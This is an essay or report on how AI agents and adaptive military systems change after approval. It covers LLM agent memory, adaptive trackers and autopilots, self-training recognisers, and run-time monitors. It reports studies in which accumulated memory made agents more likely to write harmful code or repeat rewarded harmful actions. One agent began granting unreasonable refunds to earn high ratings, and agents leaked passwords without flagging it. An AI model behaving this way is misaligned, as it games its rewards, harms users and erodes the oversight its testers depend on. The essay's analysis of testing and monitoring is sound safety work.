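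Neural networks that adapt their behaviour with fixed weights are older than language models. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) cites an overview of them from 2002. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next. Suppose such a network plays two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. It receives its past choices and winnings as input, its hidden state builds up a record of them, and it starts to favour the better machine. During training, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a slow algorithm adjusts the weights only once every few attempts, and the hidden state adapts quickly in between. On new tasks, the trained *RL²* network performed nearly as well as hand-designed algorithms with mathematical guarantees.

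If someone clears the hidden state, the network loses what it learned while running and performs as it did at the start. The same happens to a language model when a conversation ends, unless something keeps a record of the conversation.

### What happens between a note and an answer

Agent memory is that record. After a task, the agent writes either a raw log of what happened or a short lesson, such as "netted trucks reach the northern tree line after dark", and stores it in a file or database. When a new task arrives, a search program retrieves the entries that seem relevant, often by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The program then places these entries in the model's context next to the new task, and the model answers.

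Some agents don't use the search program. OpenClaw, an agent that works on its user's own computer, keeps plain text files that it reads and edits directly (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, *Remembering More, Risking More*, 2026).

Let *m* be everything in the agent's memory and *x* the new task. The retrieved notes *c*, the answer *y* and the updated memory *m*′ are then

*c* = *R*(*x*, *m*)

*y* = *f*(*x*, *c*; *w*)

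*m*′ = *U*(*m*, *x*, *y*)

where *R* is the search, *f* the language model with weights *w*, and *U* the procedure that writes new notes. Testers can approve *R*, *f* and *U*, and all three can stay exactly as they were, but *y* can still change because *m* does. In many agents the same language model also carries out *U*. A mistake in today's answer can then become tomorrow's note, and the model may rely on it when it writes the next one.

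### Agents that improve through notes alone

Two designs from 2023 made this approach popular. In Reflexion, an agent wrote down why it had failed and used those notes on its next attempt. Voyager, an agent that played the computer game Minecraft, saved working programs to a library and reused them.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave one model three roles. The generator attempts the task, the reflector looks for lessons in what went right or wrong, and the curator turns those lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a "playbook". Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the generator.

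The researchers tried this on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without a playbook. It averaged 56.1% when it extended a playbook after each test task, and 59.5% when it had also built one up on practice tasks beforehand. It had no access to the correct solutions, but it received feedback on whether its code had run.

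The method depends heavily on such feedback. In a test of labelling figures in financial documents, the same model scored 70.7% without a playbook, 76.7% with a playbook it built using the correct answers, and 67.3% with one it built without them. A military planner often lacks the correct answers too. If it sends the drone to the tree line and the drone reports nothing, there may have been no trucks, or the recogniser may have missed them. The planner could record a false lesson in either case.

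Notes can also disappear suddenly. Under an older method, the model rewrote its entire file of notes after every task. In one AppWorld run, the file had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the file to 122 tokens and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no notes.

### When more notes make an agent worse

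To rule out poor experience as the cause of poor results, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that the language model GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions provided, and revised its written lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it failed on about 46% of them. When it drew its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

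The researchers also gave a coding agent full control over its notes and ran it with four different models on a stream of similar puzzles:

| Model | No notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them, so the decline doesn't always cancel the benefit. But a tester who examined the GLM 5.2 agent at its peak would have reported twice its final success rate, even though its weights never changed.

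Most of the damage comes from rewriting lessons. In a related experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it edited its old lessons in place, 64.0% when it could only add and delete lessons, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records and wrote no lessons. When the model rewrites, it merges lessons from different kinds of puzzle or leaves out the conditions under which a lesson applies. Similarly, a planner might shorten "netted trucks reach the northern tree line after dark" to "trucks use tree lines" and send the drone to the wrong tree line at noon.

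Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed their playbook to avoid such losses by making small additions instead of full rewrites. The later tests suggest this only sometimes works. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran the playbook method on AppWorld without correct answers, it raised one model's success rate from 68% to 74%, left another at 52% and lowered a third from 66% to 65%. Giving the third model the raw records raised its rate to 73%.

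*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) reports that, across 805 saved memories from 13 memory designs, the similarity of a memory's entries to one another did not predict whether the memory would go bad. Testers would find a simple early warning useful, and similarity was a candidate because the experiences an agent stores become more alike over time, which makes them harder to tell apart in a search.

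### When harmless notes lead to unsafe behaviour

An agent can become better at its job and less safe at the same time. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. The agent then worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarised its strategies. With those summaries in its context, it refused only 54.4% of harmful requests, and the success rate of the attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9%.

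They also wrote 40 short histories in which an agent had earned good ratings for some action, then gave the agent a new case where that action would do harm. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had pleased earlier patients advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Several leading models repeated the well-rated action in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer.

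An agent's behaviour can change suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. A planning agent might similarly learn to make reckless proposals if officers praised one that happened to work.

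Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a more gradual rise. Their agents handled messages for a medical practice, a university registrar and employees of the energy company Enron. Every 200 messages, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory. They tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it add to the memory, and repeated every request with no memory. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and traceable to something in the memory.

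In the two invented offices, the designs that searched widely through old entries reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%. A design that kept only recent entries often stayed between 10% and 20%. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a trial run. Randomly chosen requests produced lower rates, but these also rose as stored material accumulated. Shuffling the messages didn't remove the rise, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

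Correct notes can combine into a false statement. In one example, an agent had handled two messages about severance pay, one for £15,000 and one for £25,000, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that neither message supported.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that could use a computer's files and commands. They did not change the note that could lead an agent to reveal a password, but added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes around it. In all seven combinations of model and software, the agents revealed passwords more often as the number of harmless notes increased, and none flagged the problem. The researchers suggest that safety instructions lose influence as memory grows. If so, a planner's list of places it must never propose for attack could also lose influence, since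 the list is text in the context. But this may depend on the task. In the puzzle experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, padding the context to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

Notes about people can also lead an agent to reinforce those people's biases. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this using stored facts about users, and the median failure rate was 97%. A planner with a note that its commander expects an attack from the north may therefore keep finding reasons to expect one.

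These experiments show that an agent's behaviour can change after testing even when its weights are frozen. None of them involved a military agent, though, and refusing to write harmful code is quite different from choosing where to send a drone.

### Which agents armed forces use, and what those agents keep

The best-documented military example is GenAI.mil, the American platform for building custom assistants. It started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Claude is missing because Anthropic wanted contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has cleared the platform's models for sensitive but unclassified information.

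Most of the work is routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, mentions personnel matters, logistics and contracting. TechRadar reported that staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and ran about 25,000 sessions a day, so the average agent ran about once every four days. Some jobs are closer to operations. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another cut the time to report an event on the ground from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

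It is harder to establish whether these agents remember anything between sessions. The military version of Grok has "persistent projects and reusable playbooks", according to an official release quoted in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Department of War lists files, projects and custom assistants among the main features of its ChatGPT and plans to add more over time. Users can therefore probably keep material from one session to the next. The announcements leave open whether an agent writes notes on its own, whether it uses them in unrelated tasks, and who can inspect or delete them.

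Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that the military ChatGPT keeps its data within its own environment and that nobody uses the data to train the models. That promise protects secrets and keeps the weights unchanged, but the system could still store notes.

These are all American systems, and the announcements cover unclassified work. Edwards reported in July that the department plans to bring GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. These sources don't establish whether memory carries over in classified planning agents, such as those in the Pentagon's Agent Network, or in the agents of other armed forces.

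### Databases have memories too

A software engineer might find this unremarkable, because databases, navigation systems and air-defence computers all store state, and testers have approved them for decades without requiring that state to stay fixed.

Accumulated state has also caused a military system to fail. In February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours. A tiny rounding error in its clock, which a restart would have cleared, had grown to about a third of a second, so the battery searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

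The case supports the objection, because ordinary engineering could have prevented the failure. The clock error grew by the same amount every hour, so an engineer could calculate how long the battery could safely run between restarts. No comparable formula exists for the planner's notes. The planner's behaviour might change very little over 500 notes and then a great deal with the next one.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference. A database that places 1,000 trucks on a map with a million squares can hold 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ different combinations of positions, but nobody needs to test them all, because the same short program handles every row and a wrong entry misplaces only one truck. An agent's notes are also large, and *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports contexts of up to 86,000 tokens. But any note can affect any later answer, and notes can combine. MeriTalk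 quotes a Broadcom executive's hypothetical case in which an AI system reads separate files on maintenance, supplies and deployments and works out which units will soon be in trouble, although "no single document contained that assessment".

A tester can measure the notes' influence by giving the planner the same requests with and without the notes and counting how often its proposals differ. As with a small weight update, this rate limits how much worse the planner can have become. Suppose 1% of the planner's proposals are unacceptable when its memory is empty. If the notes change 2% of proposals, at most 3% are unacceptable, and the original test is still useful. If the notes change 40%, as many as 41% could be unacceptable, and the original test provides almost no assurance.

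The objection therefore holds for an agent whose memory contains only its user's rank and preferred report format, provided a test confirms that these notes have little effect on its behaviour. It does not hold for an agent that uses its notes to decide where to search or what to attack.

### What a tester can fix or record

The simplest safeguard is to start every session with an empty memory. The agent then begins in the state that the testers examined, although its context still changes during the session. But it also loses everything it learned in earlier sessions. DeepSeek-V3.1 would drop back from 59.5% to 42.4% on AppWorld, and the agents in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues would lose what they gained by rereading their earlier attempts. Users may also work around the rule. An officer who is tired of explaining the camouflage netting every morning may save the explanation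 in a text file and paste it into each session, which would give the agent a memory that nobody has registered.

A less drastic option is to limit how much of its past the agent can read. In the office experiments, the design that kept only recent entries was the only one whose violations stayed nearly constant. But a planner that remembers only the last three days will forget a minefield that a patrol reported three weeks ago, so the limit should apply to the agent's own notes and not to warnings and standing orders, which people can keep in a separate file.

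Another option is to check notes as the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks for signs of trouble, such as a note about a different person, before the model answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations in the two invented offices, but judging from its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. If the agent answers without memory after each warning, it will often lose notes it should have used.

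With versioned memory, the planner can write new notes at any time but uses only the last approved set until someone has checked the additions. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* cites an experiment in which an agent kept up its performance with a frozen memory, but when it updated the memory itself, it did worse than with no memory. MeriTalk reports that the Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, already relies on a curated collection of approved guidance.

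Keeping the versions takes very little storage. At about four bytes per token, 86,000 tokens take up roughly 350 kilobytes, so a thousand complete copies would fit into 350 megabytes. To replay a decision, an investigator also needs a record of the version of the language model, its instructions, the search program and the notes it retrieved. Keeping the raw evidence helps too. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can revise its own notes but not the recorded history behind them. A technician who finds a false note can then trace it to its source, delete it, and look for other notes that repeat the mistake.

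The main drawback of versioned memory is delay. If an officer approves notes every Sunday, the planner can't use Monday's discovery about the netted trucks for six days, and the enemy may have moved them by then. Daily approval shortens the wait but leaves less time for each check. The severance pay case shows that reading the notes is not enough, so each new set also needs a run of test requests before the planner uses it.

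Testers can also examine the agent with the kind of memory it will have after weeks of use. They feed it recorded messages from an exercise, save copies of its memory at several ages, and give the agent the same requests with each copy. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports that agents generally did worse when their histories covered three months instead of a week, partly because they relied on outdated entries. According to its subtitle, *Ground Truth First* (2026) found that the rankings of memory designs changed as the length of use increased, so the best design in a one-day trial may not be the best after a month.

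Many requests to one saved memory don't count as independent trials. If the memory contains a false note about white vans, the note may affect all 59 requests or none of them, just as 59 trucks filmed on the same flight share the same conditions. To support a claim of 95% reliability after six weeks of use, testers would need 59 separate six-week histories without a failure. Running these histories is far more practical for a planner than for a drone, because computers can run them in parallel and much faster than real time. The hard part is writing 59 histories that resemble a war, with an enemy who reacts to the planner's proposals.

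The result would apply only to histories of the lengths tested. A test at week four would have missed a collapse in week five, so an approval based on six-week histories should end after six weeks. The unit would then have to clear the planner's memory or have someone review it, just when the planner had the most experience of this enemy.

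## Can a system's own adjustments be bounded before the mission?

A planner's notes can contain anything a language model can write, so testers can only sample the ways the planner might change. Many systems that adjust themselves have much less freedom. The drone's moving threshold has only sixteen settings, and image trackers, adaptive autopilots and recognisers that train their own weights fall somewhere between the threshold and the planner. If testers can work out the worst changes such a system could make to itself, they can approve it with its adjustments included.

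### Trackers that redraw their target

An image tracker follows one object through a video after a person or a recogniser has picked it out. It keeps a small picture of the object, called a template, and looks for the best match in each new frame. A truck looks different once it turns or drives into shade, so many trackers update the template during tracking.

Bolme, Beveridge and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Object Tracking using Adaptive Correlation Filters*, published a simple method of this kind called MOSSE. Its template is a filter, a grid of numbers that gives a sharp peak where the target is. Once the tracker has found the target in a new frame, it blends what it sees there into the filter. MOSSE actually keeps two running averages and divides one by the other, but both follow the same rule:

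new average = η × new frame + (1 − η) × old average

The researchers found that a learning rate η of 0.125 let the filter adapt quickly and stay robust. At this rate, each new frame gets a weight of one eighth, and the weight of each older frame shrinks by an eighth. After 30 updates (about a second of ordinary video), the first frame's weight is 0.875³⁰, or about 2%. The last five frames make up almost half of the average.

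A second after an operator selects a truck, the tracker is following a picture built almost entirely from its own recent estimates of where the truck is. That picture usually still shows the truck. But if the tracker is half a pixel off in each frame and learns the error each time, it will be 50 pixels off after 100 frames.

The filters tracked perfectly on four of seven standard test videos. Most failures came when the target turned away from the camera. In one video, a man turns his head and the tracked point slides from the middle of his face to his eye. When a target turns like this, background can fill much of the tracking window, and the filter adapts to the background too. When the target turns back, the tracker sometimes follows the background instead.

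MOSSE has a safeguard against this. It compares the height of the peak with the rest of the filter's output:

strength = (peak − average of the rest) / spread of the rest

If the peak is 0.90, the average 0.10 and the spread 0.02, the strength is 40, which is in the normal range of 20 to 60. If the truck drives behind a barn and the peak drops to 0.24, the strength falls to 7. The researchers found that the target is usually hidden or lost at about that level, so the tracker can stop updating and wait. In their videos, drift and failure always came with low values. However, the strength measures how well the frame matches the current filter, so a filter that has already adapted to a shed could produce a high value while tracking the shed.

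A tracker can also keep an older picture for comparison. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2017) combined a filter that adapts quickly with a longer memory of the target's appearance, so that the tracker can recover after losing the target. Some recent trackers don't use a blended template. Meta's SAM 2 (2024) has fixed weights and keeps in memory both recent frames and the frame in which the user marked the object, so newer frames don't replace the user's choice.

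The best update rate depends on the design. Galoogahi, Fagg and Lucey (2017), in *Learning Background-Aware Correlation Filters for Visual Tracking*, tried rates from 0.01 to 0.02 on a different tracker and got the best results at 0.0125. At that rate, the first frame keeps 69% of its original weight after 30 updates. The rate is a single number in a settings file, but changing it from 0.0125 to 0.125 makes a tracker discount earlier frames ten times as fast, so testers should treat the rate as part of the approved version.

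### Trackers in missiles

A missile that tracks its target by camera has to cope with the target looking larger as it approaches. If the missile flies at 250 metres per second towards a truck 5 kilometres away, the truck will look twice as large after ten seconds. Parry, Marshall and Markham (1997), in *Tracking targets in FLIR images by region template correlation*, studied an infrared camera inside a missile and warned that this magnification, together with noise, can make a tracked point drift.

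Patents provide the best public evidence that military trackers update their templates. *Correlation tracker breaklock detection* describes trackers that average recent images to make the template. *Adaptive updating processor for use in an area correlation video tracker* describes one that replaces its template only when the match passes a threshold. In *Apparatus and method for tracking a target*, a second tracker supplies the new template, so the first tracker's errors don't build up in it.

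*Correlation filters for target reacquisition in trackers* is the most relevant paper because it covers a guided missile. The tracker stores a signature of the target from the first frame and checks later matches against it. If a match passes, the tracker uses the new image to build its next filter. If not, a different set of filters finds the aim point again. The missile can therefore follow a target as its appearance changes, while still checking it against the target somebody originally selected.

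A patent shows what an inventor wanted to protect, which may differ from what an army bought, so none of these patents establishes that a particular missile in service works this way. The evidence for small drones is even weaker. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a sales page, contrasts basic terminal guidance by template matching with the company's own system, which can recognise a target again after losing sight of it. But a drone can match against a fixed template, so template matching doesn't imply that the drone updates its template in flight.

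Computer scientists readily call this learning. Bolme and colleagues write that their filters are "trained online", and η is a learning rate. The patents use words like "updating". Under the strict weights view, a MOSSE tracker learns about 30 times a second, because training sets the numbers that make up its filter. Few lawyers would want a new review after each update, and none is needed. The filter starts afresh with each target, so testers can treat a whole engagement as a single trial and count how often the tracker ends up on the wrong object.

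### Autopilots that set their own gains

An autopilot measures the difference between where an aircraft is pointing and where it should be pointing, and moves the control surfaces to correct the error. The gain determines how strongly the autopilot reacts. The same movement of a control surface has much more effect in dense air than in thin air, so one gain rarely suits a whole flight.

The usual solution is gain scheduling. Before the flight, engineers work out suitable gains for many combinations of speed and altitude and put them in a table, where the autopilot looks them up. According to a 2025 paper on missile autopilots, this approach is still common, although designing the gains for every condition is slow and expensive. The gains change in flight, but testers can read every value in the table beforehand.

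An adaptive controller sets its own gains. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles* (2020) distinguishes two methods. An indirect controller first estimates properties of the aircraft, such as how strongly it responds to its fins, and calculates the gains from them. A direct controller skips the estimate and adjusts the gains to reduce the error. The presentation focuses on direct control because missiles must respond quickly.

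A simple model shows why the gain matters. Let *e* be the error in the nose angle, *g* the gain, and *b* the effect of one degree of fin movement before the next correction. After the correction, the error is

*e*′ = (1 − *gb*)*e*

Suppose *b* is 0.1 in thin air and the gain *g* is 10. Then *gb* = 1, and the error disappears in one step. In denser air lower down, *b* is 0.5. With the same gain, *gb* = 5, so an error of 1 degree becomes 4 degrees in the opposite direction, then 16 degrees in the original direction. At that height, the gain has to stay below 4 for errors to shrink.

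### The X-15's last flight

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the MH-96 was designed to keep the gain as high as possible without making the aircraft unstable. The controller monitored its own output for oscillation at the frequencies where instability would first appear. It lowered the gain when the oscillation was above a set level and raised the gain when the oscillation was below that level.

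The X-15's adaptive controller worked well for most of the programme. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights. The controller was most useful during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest. Engineers could design it without precise knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. It often missed the ideal gain, but pilots usually didn't notice.

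On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to about 266,000 feet. The following timeline is from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr. About a minute after launch, electrical arcing in an onboard experiment began to disturb the aircraft's systems. The aircraft drifted off its heading and later went into a spin. Adams came out of the spin after three turns, but seven seconds later the adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth at maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up after another 17 seconds, and Adams was killed.

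Engineers set minimum and maximum values in advance for the MH-96's few adjustable gains, but those limits didn't prevent the accident. A maximum that is useful in thin air can be far too high in dense air. In the example above, a gain of 10 is ideal at one height and disastrous at another. Testers therefore have to try the permitted range in every flight condition, or engineers have to make the limits change with the conditions.

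The signal that was supposed to lower the gain could also fail. NASA reported that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights. Large signals had saturated the electronics, so the part that adjusted the gain did not detect the oscillation, and the gain rose when it should have fallen. The pitch and roll controls also shared the same tail surfaces, so when one used all the available movement, the other had none. That happened again on the last flight, immediately after the spin.

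Barshi and colleagues conclude that the adaptive controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft, but that the electrical fault started the accident. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had called it off when they saw signs of trouble. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also point to failed instruments and poorly designed pilot displays. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Few crewed vehicles have had such a controller, so this record is only partly reassuring.

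### What a stability proof assumes

The MH-96 had no mathematical guarantee that its adjustments would keep the aircraft stable. Engineers have since developed adaptive controllers that have such a guarantee under stated assumptions.

Suppose a steady crosswind pushes a drone sideways with an unknown strength θ. The autopilot corrects for its current estimate of the wind, *q*. Let *v* be the drone's unwanted sideways speed and *k* a positive number that describes how strongly the fixed part of the autopilot resists it. The speed then changes at the rate

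d*v*/d*t* = −*kv* + θ − *q*

The adaptive part raises *q* while the drone is drifting with the wind and lowers it when the drone is moving the other way:

d*q*/d*t* = *cv*

where *c* is a positive number that determines how fast the autopilot adapts. To show that this can't run away, engineers define one quantity that combines the speed error and the error in the wind estimate:

*V* = *v*²/2 + (θ − *q*)²/(2*c*)

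Working out its rate of change from the two rules above, the terms that contain θ − *q* cancel, and what remains is

d*V*/d*t* = −*kv*²

This is never positive, so *V* can't grow. If the drone's errors both start small, neither can become large. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function, and they can use it to prove results about infinitely many possible flights before the drone takes off.

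The proof assumes that the wind is steady, that the drone measures its sideways speed correctly, and that the motors can deliver any correction the autopilot commands. If the wind is too strong for the motors to counter, *v* stays positive and *q* keeps growing. When the wind drops, the drone lurches the other way. Delays, a flexible airframe and the gaps between digital measurements can also violate these assumptions.

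Dydek and colleagues designed a modern controller for the X-15 that accounts for how far the control surfaces can move. They simulated the accident as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated MH-96 lost control and went into a spinning dive. The new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. Their proof requires known limits for the control surfaces and a model of the aircraft around a set of chosen flight conditions.

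"Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited" concludes that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern design, but its simulations show only that its controller could survive one plausible version of the accident. No recorded data from the accident flight were available for the simulations, and some of the flight's events, such as the pilot's recovery from the spin, didn't occur in them. The simulated fault was also much simpler than a real electrical disturbance that affects the instruments as well.

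NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System, the agency's large rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15. The adaptive controller adjusts the gain of a conventional controller between a fixed minimum and maximum.

### Neural networks that learn in flight

NASA also tested a neural network that learned in flight on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The network used the aircraft's measured responses to adjust the flight controls in real time, and engineers simulated damage to see whether the network helped. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a test in which the simulated fault was a tail surface stuck in place.

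Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the early flights showed promise when the simulated damage made the aircraft less stable. The network brought little or no improvement with simulated control-surface failures. It was also prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot and the aircraft keep overcorrecting for each other. Pilots adapt too, so a proof that treats the pilot's commands as given may miss this problem.

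Neural-Fly, a method that O'Connell, Shi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology published in 2022, leaves much less for the aircraft to learn in the air. They trained a network on 12 minutes of data from a small drone flying in different winds. The network learned patterns in how air pushes on the drone that are common to all winds. They then fixed it, and in flight the drone adjusted only the coefficients that combine these patterns:

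predicted force = *a*₁φ₁(*x*) + *a*₂φ₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙφₙ(*x*)

Here *x* is the drone's current motion, the functions φ come from the fixed network, and the coefficients *a* change several times a second. The drone flew accurately in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, about twice as strong as any in the training data.

This arrangement makes the learned correction much easier to bound. Suppose each φ always stays between −1 and 1, and engineers limit each of three coefficients to between −2 and 2 newtons. The correction can then never exceed 6 newtons, whatever the drone encounters. If the motors can always overcome 6 newtons, the rest of the autopilot can still control the drone even when the correction is completely wrong.

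The drone also gets reliable feedback. It predicts a force, and its sensors measure how it actually accelerates. The difference shows how wrong the prediction was, so the drone can correct a bad coefficient almost immediately.

The closest case in a weapon is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an American kit that turns unguided bombs into guided ones. Wise and Lavretsky (2019), of Boeing, describe a JDAM controller that adds an adaptive part to a conventional baseline to tolerate larger errors in the engineers' model of the bomb. Other engineers say a neural-network version has been implemented on JDAM. This work went beyond the laboratory, but these sources don't establish how many bombs in service adapt in flight.

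People use different names for similar changes. Lee (2022), partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, describes a method that updates a small aircraft's autopilot gains in flight and calls it "in situ learning". Boeing's engineers call their method adaptive control. A legal reviewer would care more about whether the adjustment can change where the bomb lands than about its name.

### Recognisers that train themselves in use

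A recogniser doesn't get the kind of feedback an autopilot gets. If the drone mistakes a market stall for a truck, no sensor reading reveals the error a moment later. Methods that update a recogniser's weights during use, known as test-time adaptation, therefore need a substitute for that feedback.

The best-known is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses the model's own confidence. For each batch of new images, Tent recalculates the averages and spreads in the model's normalisation steps. It then trains the scale and shift of those steps to reduce the entropy of the model's answers, which is a measure of how uncertain they are:

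*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. Suppose the model is 60% sure that a shape is a truck and 40% sure that it is a trailer. The entropy is 0.67. If training changes this to 90% and 10%, the entropy drops to 0.33.

Haze or snow often makes a model less certain without making it useless, and in such cases Tent can improve its accuracy considerably. But entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is right. A model that is 90% sure the shape is a truck has an entropy of 0.33, and so does a model that is 90% sure it is a trailer. If a model leans towards "truck", Tent tends to make it more certain of "truck", even if it is looking at a trailer. A model that calls every object a truck with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

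Even if a system trains only its normalisation steps, testers can't work through the combinations of values as they can with one threshold or three coefficients. Those steps contain less than 1% of the model's parameters, but that is still about 53,000 numbers in a widely used image model with about 25 million weights.

These methods often fail slowly. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of them on very long streams of images in which disturbances such as blur and noise changed gradually. All but one eventually did worse than the same model without adaptation, including some designed to avoid this. A short test would not have revealed the problem, because the same methods can perform very well at first.

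The researchers then tried a deliberately simple method: they let the model adapt but reset it to its original weights every 1,000 steps. This matched or beat the more sophisticated methods. The result suggests that returning a drone's model to its approved weights after each sortie might prevent a slow collapse with little loss of accuracy. How often to reset still depends on how fast the model can go wrong. A two-hour flight at 30 frames a second contains 216,000 frames, so a model that adapts throughout could go wrong before the sortie ends.

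Work from 2025 still treats collapse as a problem. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports that models that train on entropy often end up giving every image the same label, and changes the training to make this less likely. *ReservoirTTA* keeps several specialised versions of a model and sends each image to a suitable one. This helps when the same conditions return, but testers would have several changing models to account for instead of one.

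### Why new skills displace old ones

Updating weights can also damage skills that nobody meant to change. Take a very simple recogniser that describes each object with a few numbers *x* and calculates a score by multiplying them by weights *w* and adding the results. To raise the score of a new example, a training step adds a small multiple of that example to the weights:

*w*′ = *w* + *rx*

The score of any other object *z* then changes by *r*(*x* · *z*), where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. Let a netted truck be (1, 2, 0), a covered market stall (1, 2, 1) and a bus (0, 0, 3). With *r* = 0.02, the step raises the scores of both the truck and the stall by 0.10, even though the drone has never seen a stall. The bus's score doesn't change.

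The same thing happens in large networks, though the overlaps are much harder to predict. A step that helps with snow may undo some of the model's training on dust, and after a week in the snow the drone may do badly when it returns to the desert. One remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for the original task. Niu, Wu and colleagues used such a penalty in their 2022 method, EATA, which also skipped images for which the model's predictions were uncertain. EATA was the only method that didn't do worse than the unadapted model in the *RDumb* tests. A penalty makes large changes less likely but doesn't rule them out, so testers can't treat it as a limit.

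The hypothetical drone that trains on a truck it has followed under a net has a better training signal than Tent, because its label comes from the tracker and doesn't rely solely on the recogniser's own output. But tracking errors can produce wrong labels, and one second of drift can affect the weights for weeks. An enemy who understands the method could cause that drift on purpose, for example by driving a real truck close behind a decoy.

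Changes to a model's weights can be temporary. In 2024, Sun, Li and colleagues designed language models whose hidden state is a small network that takes a training step as the model reads each piece of text. Google's *Titans* (2025) uses a similar idea for memory. Engineers can discard the updated weights when a new text begins, as they would any other state. Under the strict weights view, this is learning, but to a tester it resembles a MOSSE tracker that starts afresh with every target.

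### A monitor that can take over

If testers can't predict what a learning component will do, engineers can try to limit the consequences. Run-time assurance pairs a complex component with a simple monitor and a simple backup. The monitor checks many times a second whether the system is about to violate a set condition, and if it is, the backup takes control. Testers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. The F-16 fighter has a related system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground.

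Suppose a drone must not cross a border. It flies at speed *v*, can brake at a rate *a*, and needs a time *t* to react. Its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

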